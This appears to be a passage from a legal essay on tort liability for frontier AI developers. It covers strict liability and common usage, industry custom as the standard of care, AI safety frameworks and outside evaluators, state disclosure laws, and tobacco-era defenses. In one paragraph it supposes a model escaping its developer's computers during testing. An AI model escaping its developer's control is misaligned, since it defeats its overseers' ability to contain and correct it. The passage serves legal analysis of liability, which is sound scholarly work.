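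In *Southern Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), Florida's Supreme Court classed the car as a dangerous instrumentality, which made owners vicariously liable for the negligence of anyone they entrusted with their cars. The victim still had to show that the driver was careless, but the owner could be liable without having done anything wrong. By then the country had about 8 million cars. In 1990 the same court defended the doctrine as a way to pay for "the carnage on our roads," so the scale of the harm had become a reason to keep it.

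Legislators were less attached to owner liability. In 1999 Florida capped what a private owner owes when a borrower causes a crash. In 2005 Congress passed the Graves Amendment, which bars states from holding car rental and leasing companies liable merely because they own the vehicle. By then both businesses had large fleets and many customers, which fits the prediction that lawmakers protect services people rely on. But the amendment left careless drivers and careless rental companies liable, and it did not protect car manufacturers.

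### Carmakers

Until the twentieth century a manufacturer generally owed a duty of care only to its direct customer, except when the product was dangerous by nature, like poison. Carmakers sold to dealers, so the rule protected them from lawsuits by drivers. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a wooden wheel on Donald MacPherson's Buick broke apart and the car threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and could have found the flaw by inspecting it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, held that Buick owed MacPherson reasonable care, because a badly made car was sure to endanger people and Buick knew that the dealer would resell it. Cardozo thus relied on the danger of cars to extend a maker's liability for negligence, although the Georgia court had not considered that danger enough to hold owners strictly liable.

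Wide use became an argument for liability in *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960). Helen Henningsen was driving a new Plymouth when the steering wheel spun in her hands and the car hit a wall. Chrysler relied on a standard warranty that limited its obligation to replacing defective parts. The major carmakers all used the same form, so a buyer could not get better terms from a competitor. New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to enforce the limit. It called the car "a common and necessary adjunct of daily life," and gave this as a reason for placing a special obligation on its maker.

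The next dispute concerned crashes that the car had not caused. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), another vehicle struck a Chevrolet station wagon from the side and killed the driver. His widow argued that a frame with side rails would have protected him. The federal appeals court in Chicago rejected the claim because a car's intended purpose did not include collisions, even if the maker could foresee them. The court noted that General Motors also knew people sometimes drive into water, but no one suggested it had a duty to equip cars with pontoons.

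Two years later, in *Larsen v. General Motors*, the appeals court in St. Louis reached the opposite result. Erling Larsen had been in a head-on collision in a Chevrolet Corvair, and the impact drove the steering column back into his head. The court cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills someone. It reasoned that crashes were "statistically inevitable," so a reasonable designer would take them into account. The maker would owe only for the injury that the design added to what the driver would have suffered anyway. Other courts followed *Larsen*, and in 1977 the Chicago court abandoned *Evans*.

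*Larsen* is good evidence that a technology's spread can strengthen liability. An isolated collision looks like misuse of the car, but once there are millions, collisions are a condition of ordinary driving, which the reasonable care required by negligence has to cover. Juries could now assess injuries that had once given victims no claim against the maker. But the frequency of collisions was not enough on its own to bring about this change. More than 30,000 Americans died on the roads in most years of the 1930s, and the courts took another three decades to reach this result. The *Evans* judges also knew that crashes were common, but they disagreed with the *Larsen* judges about what a car was for.

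In the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, Congress authorized federal safety standards for new vehicles and barred states from setting different standards for the same aspect of performance. The Act also provided that complying with a federal standard does not exempt anyone from common-law liability, so a carmaker could meet every federal standard and still be held liable to an injured driver.

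The Supreme Court later found an exception based on preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, including state tort claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), Alexis Geier had hit a tree in a 1987 Honda Accord that had seat belts but no airbag, and she claimed that the lack of an airbag made the design defective. The federal rule for that model year deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint and phase them in gradually. The Court held, five to four, that a verdict requiring airbags would defeat that plan, so federal law preempted her claim.

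In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court declined to extend this protection. Thanh Williamson died in a minivan's middle row, in an aisle seat with only a lap belt. Federal rules let makers install either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt there. The Court saw no sign that regulators cared about preserving the choice. They had allowed lap belts mainly because they thought lap-and-shoulder belts would not be cost-effective in those seats. If that were enough to block a lawsuit, almost every federal minimum would also be a maximum. A carmaker therefore gets protection when regulators had a safety reason for giving it a choice, but not merely because it met the minimum.

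Although cars are very familiar, juries still decide large cases about their new features. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone, reached for it and ran through an intersection into a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator.

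In August 2025 a federal jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, which left Tesla with an appeal to the federal appeals court in Atlanta. One verdict is weak evidence of how often such claims succeed. But the two victims were strangers to Tesla, and the company had no defense against the claims on the ground that most Americans drive.

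### Whether frontier AI is in common usage

Weil thinks the obstacle to strict liability for AI developers is the first condition, not common usage. He writes that training and deploying frontier models are "clearly not activities of common usage, at least with current technology," because they require so much computing power. He believes frontier AI meets the first condition, but concedes that courts applying existing doctrine mechanically would probably disagree, and that calling a software project abnormally dangerous would be a substantial innovation.

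The cost of computing does not fully answer comment j. Few companies can afford to build an electric grid, yet a court can treat the grid as common because its wires run everywhere. A model that much of the population consults every day looks more like the grid than like blasting. Weil's argument is stronger for training and testing, which a handful of companies do out of public view. If a model escaped its developer's computers during a test, as in the example of the worm, the activity that caused the harm would be plainly uncommon. A court could therefore apply strict liability before a model's release and negligence afterward, even though far more people are exposed to the model after release.

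Ramakrishnan expects the label to become harder to defend even for development. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who said in April 2026 that the company's newest model, which was very good at hacking, was "not a special model." Clark expected other companies to match it soon, and open models from China to do so within a year and a half. As more developers build models with dangerous abilities, building them becomes more ordinary, so strict liability would fade just as those abilities became widespread.

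Ramakrishnan sees some justification for this. Once many attackers have powerful hacking tools, releasing another model may help defenders more than it helps attackers. That challenges Shavell's premise that the danger from one actor does not depend on how many others do the same thing. But if Ramakrishnan is right, the additional release is less dangerous, and a court could consider that under the first condition. It would not need a separate rule protecting common activities, which would also cover releases that remained very dangerous.

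In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024), the law professor Renee Henson proposes removing common usage from the strict liability test for AI. Her main example is software that hospitals use to decide which patients need extra care. Researchers found that one such tool passed over Black patients in favor of white patients who were less sick. Tools of this kind assess about 200 million Americans a year, but Henson argues that the public cannot have accepted a risk it does not know about. In a Pew survey, only 30 percent of Americans correctly identified all six everyday uses of AI they were asked about.

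This is a good answer to the argument from familiarity, at least for software that runs in the background. It is weaker for chatbots, since people know when they are using one. Henson also relies on the Second Restatement's six factors, under which a common activity can still be abnormally dangerous if it creates unusual risks. A court that follows the Third Restatement could not reach that result unless it rejected the common-usage condition or a legislature overrode it.

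Henson uses aviation as a precedent. The Second Restatement made aircraft operators strictly liable for damage on the ground, even though flying was already common, because aviation had "not yet reached the stage of development" at which victims should bear the loss. The drafters treated strict liability as suitable for an immature technology, and the law did loosen as aviation matured. Shavell cites research showing that negligence is now the norm in ground-damage suits, and Simons notes that the Third Restatement leaves the question open. Aviation is a better example than the car of strict liability weakening over time. But flying also became much safer as it spread, which may explain the change as much as familiarity does.

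All of these arguments assume that the relevant activity is the developer's. A court might instead focus on the people who use the model and treat the developer as a seller, to whom strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities rarely applies. The Third Restatement's drafters gave guns as an example, reasoning that the danger lies in their improper use rather than their sale. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is in a similar position, because it has no control over how people then use the model.

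A developer that keeps the model on its own computers is harder to describe as a mere seller. It runs the model each time a customer sends a request, and it can monitor customers and cut them off. Buick could do neither once a car had left the factory. This makes the developer more like an operator, such as a railroad or a utility, but courts also tend to call large operators' activities common. A developer could therefore argue either that it only sells the model or that it operates a pervasive service, and although these arguments are in tension, it needs to win only one.

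Even if a court rejected both, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would not protect the developer's own customers. As Simons explains, the Third Restatement excludes people who were hurt because they approached the activity to benefit from it. In states that hold airlines strictly liable for ground damage, the owner of a house hit by a plane can use the rule, but the passengers have to prove negligence. On the same reasoning, the rule would cover the owner of a machine damaged by someone else's model but not a chatbot's user.

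Users can instead sue under products liability, which common usage does not limit. If courts treat AI models as products, a developer could not defend a defective design by pointing to how many people use it, just as Tesla could not. *Larsen* suggests that the number of users might count against the developer, since misuse that would be very unlikely among a thousand users is predictable among a billion. The common-usage condition matters most for strangers whom products liability does not help, either because the model never left the company or because no reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm.

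## Industry custom as the standard of care

An injured third party who can use neither strict liability nor products liability has to prove that the developer was careless, for example by comparing it with its competitors. The same comparison can protect a developer whose competitors are just as lax. The strength of that protection depends on whether courts treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care or as the definition of it.

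### What custom proves

Under Section 13 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, following custom is evidence that a firm was careful, but a jury can still find the firm negligent. Falling short of custom is evidence of carelessness, and van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts give it a lot of weight. It is stronger evidence than compliance because the firm has to explain why its competitors found the missing precaution useful and affordable. Compliance shows only that a firm took the usual precautions.

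Some scholars want courts to defer to custom more than this. The law professor Richard Epstein argues that people who deal with each other repeatedly and by consent have good reason to settle on sensible precautions, and that a court knows less than they do and has less reason to get the answer right (Gibson 2008, *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*). The argument depends on consent, because a customer can refuse to deal with a careless firm, while a stranger injured by a customary practice had no part in forming it.

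The leading case on the subject is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, left Norfolk, Virginia, for New York, each towing three barges of coal. A gale caught them off New Jersey, and the last barge in each line sank. Both barges had leaked and their pumps had failed, so their owner was partly to blame. The federal appeals court in New York had to decide whether the tugs' owner was also to blame.

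The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day. Four other tows took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater after the morning forecast, and the evening forecast was worse. The tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* missed both because their only radios were the masters' own, and neither worked. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios. Any other line that relied on radios left its crews to bring their own.

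Judge Learned Hand held that the lack of working radios made the tugs unfit for the voyage. A good receiver cost little and could warn a crew of danger they had no other way to discover. The owner could not escape liability by pointing to what other owners did, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. Some precautions are so necessary, he wrote, that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

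Hand did not need to go that far to decide the case. He found "no custom at all" about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not, and he thought a court could safely say in such a case that the careful firms were "right, and the others too slack." The ruling also concerned seaworthiness, a shipowner's duty to provide a fit vessel, rather than ordinary negligence. Later courts nevertheless adopted Hand's broader statement as the general rule for negligence. The barge owner had hired the tugs under a contract and could have insisted on radios. Epstein's argument for deference is strongest in this kind of case, yet Hand was still willing to overrule the industry.

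*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) reviews 107 reported American decisions that discussed industry standards and concludes that compliance is almost never enough to win a case, and that noncompliance alone is rarely enough to lose one. Reported decisions leave out settlements and most jury verdicts, so the survey can't show how much custom sways a jury once a judge admits it. Hurwitz and Lu also had ChatGPT draft the survey from their case summaries, and they credit Hand with a phrase about "collective and cumulative learning" that does not appear in his opinion. Their account of any single case therefore needs checking, though their general conclusion fits the older law.

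### Medicine

Doctors have traditionally had much more protection. In a malpractice suit, a doctor who followed medical custom was not negligent, whatever the jury thought of the custom. Peters (2024) writes in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* that American doctors were subject to the ordinary rule at the start of the twentieth century and gained this privilege as their social standing rose.

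Courts let medical custom set the standard of care for doctors because they doubted that jurors could judge medical decisions and trusted doctors to put patients ahead of profit. In *Rossell v. Volkswagen* (1985), Volkswagen had placed the Beetle's battery inside the passenger compartment, and after a rollover its acid dripped onto a baby. Arizona's Supreme Court refused to give car designers the same privilege as doctors because it could not assume that carmakers would also set standards that protect the public.

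In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court refused to defer even to doctors' customary practice. Barbara Helling had seen her ophthalmologists for years before they first tested her for glaucoma, at age 32. By then she had lost much of her sight. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them has the disease. The court reasoned that the test was simple and harmless, and held the doctors negligent as a matter of law.

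Gibson thinks the profession was right. If a test cost $5, finding one case among younger patients would cost $125,000, plus the cost of following up false alarms. That may not be too much to save someone's sight, though, and the court did not calculate the cost. A later survey found that many ophthalmologists had already been testing younger patients, so the experts had probably misdescribed the custom. If so, *Helling* was a case of divided practice, like *The T.J. Hooper*.

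Washington's legislature passed a statute the next year to restore the old rule, but the state's Supreme Court decided in 1979 that the statute left *Helling* in place. Few courts followed *Helling* in declaring a medical custom negligent. Many states have since weakened the privilege less drastically, by asking what a reasonable doctor would have done rather than what doctors usually do. Peters counted 21 states that had done so by 2000, and a majority of states now use such jury instructions, according to a survey he cites. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* explains that the American Law Institute adopted a similar test in 2024, under which custom informs the standard but does not determine it.

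Peters supports the change partly because medicine has become a big business. Doctors who own a laboratory or X-ray machine order far more tests than doctors who don't, so it is harder to trust that custom reflects only patients' interests. His evidence also shows that poor customs can persist. For decades, surgeons were so sure of the radical mastectomy, a disfiguring operation for breast cancer, that they blocked trials that could have shown it was no better than less drastic surgery.

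### The state of the art and regulatory compliance

In products liability, the state-of-the-art defense lets a manufacturer argue that nobody knew how to make the product safer when it was sold. Some courts have confused the state of the art with custom, but what firms could have done can differ greatly from what they usually do. In 1932, working radios were part of the state of the art for tugs, although most owners did not supply them.

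The Texas Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Boatland of Houston v. Bailey* (1980). Samuel Bailey died after he was thrown from a motorboat that kept running and struck him. His family said the boat needed a switch to stop the engine if the driver fell out. The court allowed the seller to argue that such switches were not available when it sold the boat, because a jury cannot sensibly call a design defective for lacking something that did not yet exist.

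The defense should weaken as a technology matures, because each improvement gives later plaintiffs an alternative design. Hurwitz and Lu describe a case in which a court let a plaintiff use a later industry standard to show that a more stable machine was feasible when the defendant built its own. In another case, a court refused to treat a standard published in 1975 as proof of what the industry knew in 1974.

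Courts differ on whether manufacturers can use custom as evidence. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), a carpenter fell through a scaffold, and Pennsylvania's Supreme Court barred the maker from showing that the scaffold met industry and government standards. The court reasoned that this evidence concerns the maker's conduct, while strict liability depends on whether the product was defective. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), the driver of a pickup without electronic stability control lost control on a mountain road. California's Supreme Court allowed Toyota to show that its competitors did not fit the system as standard equipment either, but only as evidence about the cost and feasibility of the design, not to argue that Toyota had been as careful as everyone else. The jury had found for Toyota.

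Complying with safety regulations gives a firm similarly limited protection. Under the Restatement (Third), a product that violates a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risk that the regulation addresses. A product that complies may still be defective, although the jury can consider its compliance. Some legislatures give compliance more weight. Texas, for example, presumes that a carmaker is not liable if its vehicle met the relevant federal standard, though a plaintiff can overcome the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate. Except where federal law preempts the claim, as it did for Honda in the airbag case, compliance usually protects a firm fully only if a legislature has provided for it.

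The European Union's defense is narrower than one based on industry custom. A producer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In 1997 the European Court of Justice held that this knowledge means the most advanced available, not the safety practices of the producer's industry. A new directive that expressly covers software keeps a version of the defense for products sold after December 9, 2026, although member states can restrict it. An AI developer in Europe will therefore gain little from showing that its competitors missed the same defect if published research had already revealed it.

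### How custom can drift

Custom might keep safety low in two ways. An industry can be slow to adopt precautions, as most towing lines were. Custom can also penalize a firm that tries something better. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, imagine a doctor named Jane who invents a way of stabilizing the heads of people hurt in car accidents. Her method injures 2 percent of patients, compared with 5 percent for the usual method. If custom fully protects doctors who use the usual method, they pay nothing for the injuries they cause, while Jane may have to pay for all of hers. If she does, and damages are $1 million per injury, her expected liability is $20,000 per patient, even though her method prevents three injuries in every hundred patients.

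They suggest either ending custom's special status and comparing costs and benefits directly, or giving worthwhile innovations the same protection as custom. Under either reform, Jane could use her injury rates in her defense.

Gibson describes a process that raises the standard instead. A doctor examining a swollen lymph node is almost sure it is only infected, but orders an unnecessary ultrasound to avoid a lawsuit. Other doctors do the same, and ultrasound becomes customary. A doctor who wants a margin of safety against liability then has to order a biopsy too. Gibson notes that the standard would fall in the same way if firms consistently did less than the law requires.

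Whether custom becomes more or less careful depends on the incentives. Gibson relies on work by John Calfee and Richard Craswell, who showed that people facing a vague standard tend to take too much care when extra care is cheap and a finding of liability would be expensive. They tend to take too little when skipping care saves a lot and they are likely to get away with it. A low liability share therefore weakens the incentive to meet the standard and, if courts follow custom, also lowers the standard itself.

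A simple model shows how much the courts' deference matters. Suppose the ideal amount of care is 100. Each year courts set the standard at a weighted average of the ideal and the care firms took the year before, with weight *w* on the firms' care. Firms then take a fraction *m* more care than the standard requires, or less if *m* is negative. Care settles at 100(1 + *m*)(1 − *w*) / (1 − (1 + *m*)*w*) if (1 + *m*)*w* is less than 1.

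| Weight on custom | Firms aim 10 percent above the standard | Firms aim 10 percent below the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 122 | 82 |
| 0.8 | 183 | 64 |
| 1 | Rises without limit | Falls toward zero |

Putting more weight on custom magnifies whatever firms were already inclined to do. Hand's rule keeps the weight well below 1, which limits how far care can fall in a careless industry. The traditional medical rule brings the weight close to 1, as would the compromise Ball describes, in which a company that follows industry best practice is effectively safe from suit.

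### Evidence of drift

The best evidence that custom-based standards change behavior comes from medicine. Many states once judged doctors by local custom and later switched to national custom. Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, found that the gap between a state's use of various treatments and the national rate shrank by 30 to 50 percent after the switch. Frakes found no change in patients' health, so the law appears to have made practice more uniform without improving it.

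Gibson's main evidence is electronic fetal monitoring, which records a baby's heart rate during labor. American hospitals had about 1,000 machines in 1972. By 1976, 99 percent of teaching hospitals had at least one, and by 1988 doctors were using them in 62 percent of births. Failure to monitor a baby properly is a common claim in obstetric lawsuits, which tend to be expensive. A Cochrane review of 13 trials (Alfirevic et al., 2017) found that continuous monitoring halved the rate of newborn seizures but led to more cesarean sections and had no clear effect on deaths or cerebral palsy.

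This fits Gibson's theory but doesn't prove it. Hospitals also buy new machines for other reasons, such as marketing and imitating prestigious hospitals, and the fall in seizures means that monitoring had some benefit. Frakes (2015) found that defensive medicine also depends on whether doctors profit from the extra care. Few other industries have both a fear of lawsuits and customers whose insurers pay for unnecessary precautions, so Gibson's upward spiral is probably less common outside medicine.

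The evidence for Parchomovsky and Stein's theory is thinner. Peters reports that university doctors have often told him it was safer to follow their peers than to abandon a discredited practice. But X-rays, which were new in 1895, are a counterexample. Hurwitz and Lu describe how courts began to admit X-ray images as evidence in 1897, and surgeons were soon advised to use them in difficult cases to protect themselves in court. Liability can therefore speed the spread of a new device that helps defendants prove they were careful, which Jane's method would not have done.

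### Practices becoming customary in frontier AI

Some safety practices are already common among frontier developers. Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. These documents list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards the company will apply if a model acquires them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks. The leading developers also test models for dangerous abilities before release and publish some of the results.

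Having outside evaluators work inside AI companies is a newer practice. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Those groups also publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

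*The T.J. Hooper* suggests that a plaintiff may not need to prove a custom, which the practice of two companies would not establish. Only one towing line had supplied radios, and that was enough for Hand to call the others slack. A person harmed by a competitor's model could argue that inside evaluators were feasible because Anthropic and OpenAI had given them access. The argument would be weaker for harm that occurred in 2025, when there was less reason to think such access was expected. The plaintiff would also have to show that evaluators would probably have caught the flaw, which is harder than showing that a radio would have picked up a forecast.

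Custom among AI companies can also weaken safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Even so, one company's weaker practice could give another a reason to relax its own. Van der Merwe and colleagues warned of this kind of contagion in 2024. If juries then judged both companies by the new practice, the legal standard of care would fall too.

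The incentives that Calfee and Craswell describe probably push developers toward more care for some harms and less for others. When a teenager dies after long conversations with a chatbot, the records identify the product, the publicity is terrible and a warning system is fairly cheap, so the developer has good reason to do more than the law clearly requires. When a model helps someone write malicious software that damages strangers' computers, the victims may never trace it to the developer, and the developer could lose its lead by delaying a release to build better safeguards. Custom is more likely to settle too low for this second kind of harm, whose victims depend most on negligence law.

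### Disclosure laws as evidence

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its largest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models exceed a computing-power threshold. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain how it takes account of recognized standards and industry best practices. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

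New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, creates similar duties from January 2027. The version the legislature passed would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated amendments that removed that ban. The law now requires developers to disclose what they do and report serious incidents, but does not set a minimum level of safety.

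Plaintiffs can use these disclosures to help prove negligence. A developer that broke its own framework may also have broken SB 53, and in California violating a safety statute can create a presumption of negligence. The presumption applies only if the plaintiff suffered the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent. SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so the presumption would probably not help a family suing over harm to one chatbot user. The family could still use the framework as evidence. Hurwitz and Lu cite a Massachusetts decision in which a company's departure from its own safety policy counted as evidence of negligence. Published test results can also show that the developer knew of a risk.

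A defendant can answer that it published a framework, followed it and used the same methods as its competitors. This is respectable evidence of care, but complying with a disclosure law does not show that the framework was good, because a developer could comply by promising little and doing only that.

The laws may therefore encourage developers to promise less. A specific commitment, such as a promise to delay any release until outside evaluators finish their tests, gives a plaintiff something to enforce, while a promise to consider their advice does not. SB 53 limits this effect by requiring companies to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, so the public can at least see when a company weakens its commitments. It also partly counters Ramakrishnan's concern that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating risks, since a developer must now disclose whether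 it assessed catastrophic risk. But the Act lets the developer decide how thorough the assessment is.

### Whether AI custom deserves deference

The best argument for deferring to AI companies is that they know more than anyone else about how their models fail. Jurors will struggle to decide whether a company tested its model well enough for deception, as they struggle to decide whether a surgeon took enough care. Deference would also make liability more predictable, which matters when a wrong guess about the standard can cost a company billions of dollars.

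But the usual reasons for trusting custom are weak here. Hurwitz and Lu observe that customs are valuable when they record long experience with accidents, and that AI standards have appeared before much of that experience exists. A handful of companies set these standards, and those companies watch one another closely. The leading developers also identify best practices for the industry through an organization called the Frontier Model Forum. This cooperation helps them share safety methods, but a court should not mistake a standard that a few competitors agreed on for the independent judgment of many firms. AI companies are also closer to Volkswagen than to the idealized doctor, because they profit directly from releasing a model sooner.

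Epstein's argument has some force for complaints by businesses that buy access to a model, because they can compare developers and demand better safeguards. It doesn't extend to people whose computers a model helps to attack, because they never bargained with the developer. Courts would do better to keep the ordinary negligence rule, under which skipping a common precaution counts heavily against a developer, but following industry custom doesn't guarantee that it will win.

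Suppose a developer replaces much of its human testing with automated testing that catches dangerous behavior more often, but a failure still slips through. A plaintiff could argue that using fewer human testers departed from industry custom. The developer should be able to respond with the detection rates of both methods, because a jury that looks only at custom would penalize it for improving its testing.

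### Treating developers as professionals

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma proposes treating AI engineers more like doctors. They would need a license to build commercial AI products, and their profession would write its own technical standards and discipline its members. She wants engineers to have the independence to refuse when an employer tells them to build something unsafe.

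In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Bryan Choi thinks a professional malpractice standard suits work that is essential to society and on which competent experts disagree, because judging such work by one uniform rule would be arbitrary. He thinks ordinary software development fits this description better than AI does. For now he favors strict liability for AI, since society does not yet depend on it as it depends on other software. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, he would have courts move to negligence where experts agree on basic standards and to the malpractice standard where they do not.

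Choi proposes weakening liability as a technology spreads, because once people depend on it, a harsh rule might deprive them of an essential service. By his own test, the case for strict liability is weaker now than when he wrote, since more than a billion people use AI. But dependence also exposes more people to bad customs, and the traditional malpractice standard protects such customs more than any other standard does.

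Licensing might partly make up for this. Hurwitz and Lu note that the professional standard usually applies to self-regulating professions, whose members can lose their licenses as well as be held liable in court. AI engineers have no such system, so a court that gave them the doctors' defense would remove a check without replacing it. Even under Sharma's system, companies, not individual engineers, would decide when to release a model, so a licensed engineer who refused to approve an unsafe release could be overruled unless the law required her approval.

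## Tobacco and the defense that everyone knows the risk

A firm that is sued can argue that its competitors do the same thing, or that its customers knew the risk. Cigarette makers used the second defense for four decades. The first smoker sued in 1954, when almost half of American adults smoked, and no company paid damages to a smoker until the late 1990s.

### When a harmful product is not defective

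In 1965 the American Law Institute published section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which most state courts adopted. It made sellers liable for defective products that were "unreasonably dangerous." The consumer-expectations test comes from the drafters' official note on this phrase, comment i, which bases an ordinary buyer's expectations on what the community knows about the product. Under comment i, "good tobacco" is not unreasonably dangerous just because smoking may be harmful, although tobacco containing something like marijuana might be. The drafters treated whiskey and butter the same way.

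Under comment i, a cigarette that gave someone cancer through normal smoking was not considered defective, and its maker's legal position improved as the danger became better known. Likewise, under comment j, a seller did not have to warn about a danger of long or heavy use that people generally recognized.

Cigarette companies had two related defenses. Under the common-knowledge defense, a maker need not warn of a danger the public understands, even if the plaintiff had never heard of it. Under assumption of risk, a plaintiff who herself understood the danger and chose to face it traditionally lost the case. Most states now treat assumption of risk as part of comparative fault, in which the jury divides responsibility between the two sides and reduces the award by the plaintiff's share. In many states, a plaintiff who bears more than half the responsibility gets nothing.

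Wiley Grinnell started smoking Lucky Strikes in 1952, when he was nineteen, and learned in 1985 that he had lung cancer. In *American Tobacco Co. v. Grinnell* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court held that the general health risks of smoking were already common knowledge when he started. It cited a Tennessee decision from 1898, magazine articles from the 1910s and 1920s, and testimony from the family's own experts. The company argued that everyone had known the dangers in 1952, but at oral argument in 1996 its lawyer still would not agree that smoking causes lung cancer.

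The court treated addiction differently. In 1964 an advisory committee to the Surgeon General had called smoking a habit, and no Surgeon General's report called it an addiction until 1988. The court reasoned that addiction is a separate danger, because it makes a smoker much more likely to smoke heavily for decades. Someone can know that smoking is unhealthy without knowing that he may be unable to stop. The Grinnells could therefore sue over the company's failure to warn of addiction.

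Common knowledge did not defeat the family's claim about the cigarette's design either, because Texas applies the risk-utility test to designs, and what the public knows is only one factor in it. The family lost this claim because their experts conceded that no filter or reduction in tar would have saved Grinnell, so the company could show that no safer cigarette existed. A claim about pesticide residue survived. The company argued that every cigarette maker left some residue in its tobacco, but the court cited *The T.J. Hooper*, which held that a whole industry's usual practice can be negligent.

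The ruling on addiction did not help Texans who sued later, because in 1993 the state legislature had written comment i into a statute covering new suits. The family of a smoker named Sanchez also sued over addiction, in 1997, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, applied the statute and rejected their claim.

### Warning labels

Congress gave the companies further protection in the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965. From January 1966, every pack had to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." Defense lawyers could then tell jurors that the plaintiff had handled a pack with a warning on it several times a day. The Act also barred states from requiring any other statement about smoking and health on the pack, and Congress broadened that ban in 1969.

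Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey woman dying of lung cancer, sued three cigarette makers in 1983. In 1988 a jury found that one of them, Liggett, should have warned her before 1966 and had promised in its advertising that its cigarettes were safe. But the jurors also found that she had knowingly faced the danger and bore 80 percent of the responsibility, so her estate received nothing. They awarded her husband $400,000 for the broken promises, but an appeals court overturned that award.

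In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal 1965 Act did not preempt smokers' lawsuits but that the 1969 Act preempted some of their claims. The 1969 Act barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition" on cigarette advertising because of smoking's health effects, and the Court held that a jury's verdict could amount to such a requirement. Smokers could therefore no longer claim that a company's advertising after 1969 should have included stronger warnings, but they could still sue for fraud, conspiracy, broken promises or a defective design.

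The labels protected the companies because they were evidence that smokers knew the danger and because they prevented smokers from arguing that later advertising should have told them more. Congress passed the labeling laws when about four in ten adults smoked, which fits the prediction that lawmakers protect widely used products. But cigarettes also had the support of a rich industry and several tobacco-growing states, which might have won the same protection for a less popular product.

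### Forty years without a payment

Douglas, Davis and Beasley, in *Epidemiology of the third wave of tobacco litigation in the United States*, date the first wave of suits from 1954 to 1973 and the second from 1983 to 1992. Lawyers on both sides estimated that about 150 suits ended in the 1950s and 1960s, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The Second Wave of Tobacco Litigation*. Only 10 or 15 of them reached a verdict or a ruling. The U.S. Surgeon General's *Regulatory Efforts*, a chapter of a 2000 report on tobacco, cites a count of 808 suits from 1954 to 1984, all of which the tobacco companies won or outlasted.

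In the first wave of lawsuits, smokers had trouble showing that the companies could have known of the danger. A federal appeals court ruled in 1963 that a manufacturer insures its customers against foreseeable risks but not unknowable ones. A smoker who started in the early 1950s could therefore lose because the company could not have known that cigarettes caused cancer. Under the later reasoning in *Grinnell*, the same smoker could lose because everyone already knew that smoking was dangerous. Different courts adopted these positions decades apart, but together they made it very hard for such a smoker to win.

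Lawyers started the second wave of tobacco lawsuits after beating the asbestos industry. Tens of millions of potential clients could have shared the cost of proving the case, but the value of so many clients depended on the chance of winning, and jurors kept blaming smokers for smoking. The companies also refused to settle and made every case as expensive as they could. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote in an internal memo that the company had won "by making that other son of a bitch spend all of his" money.

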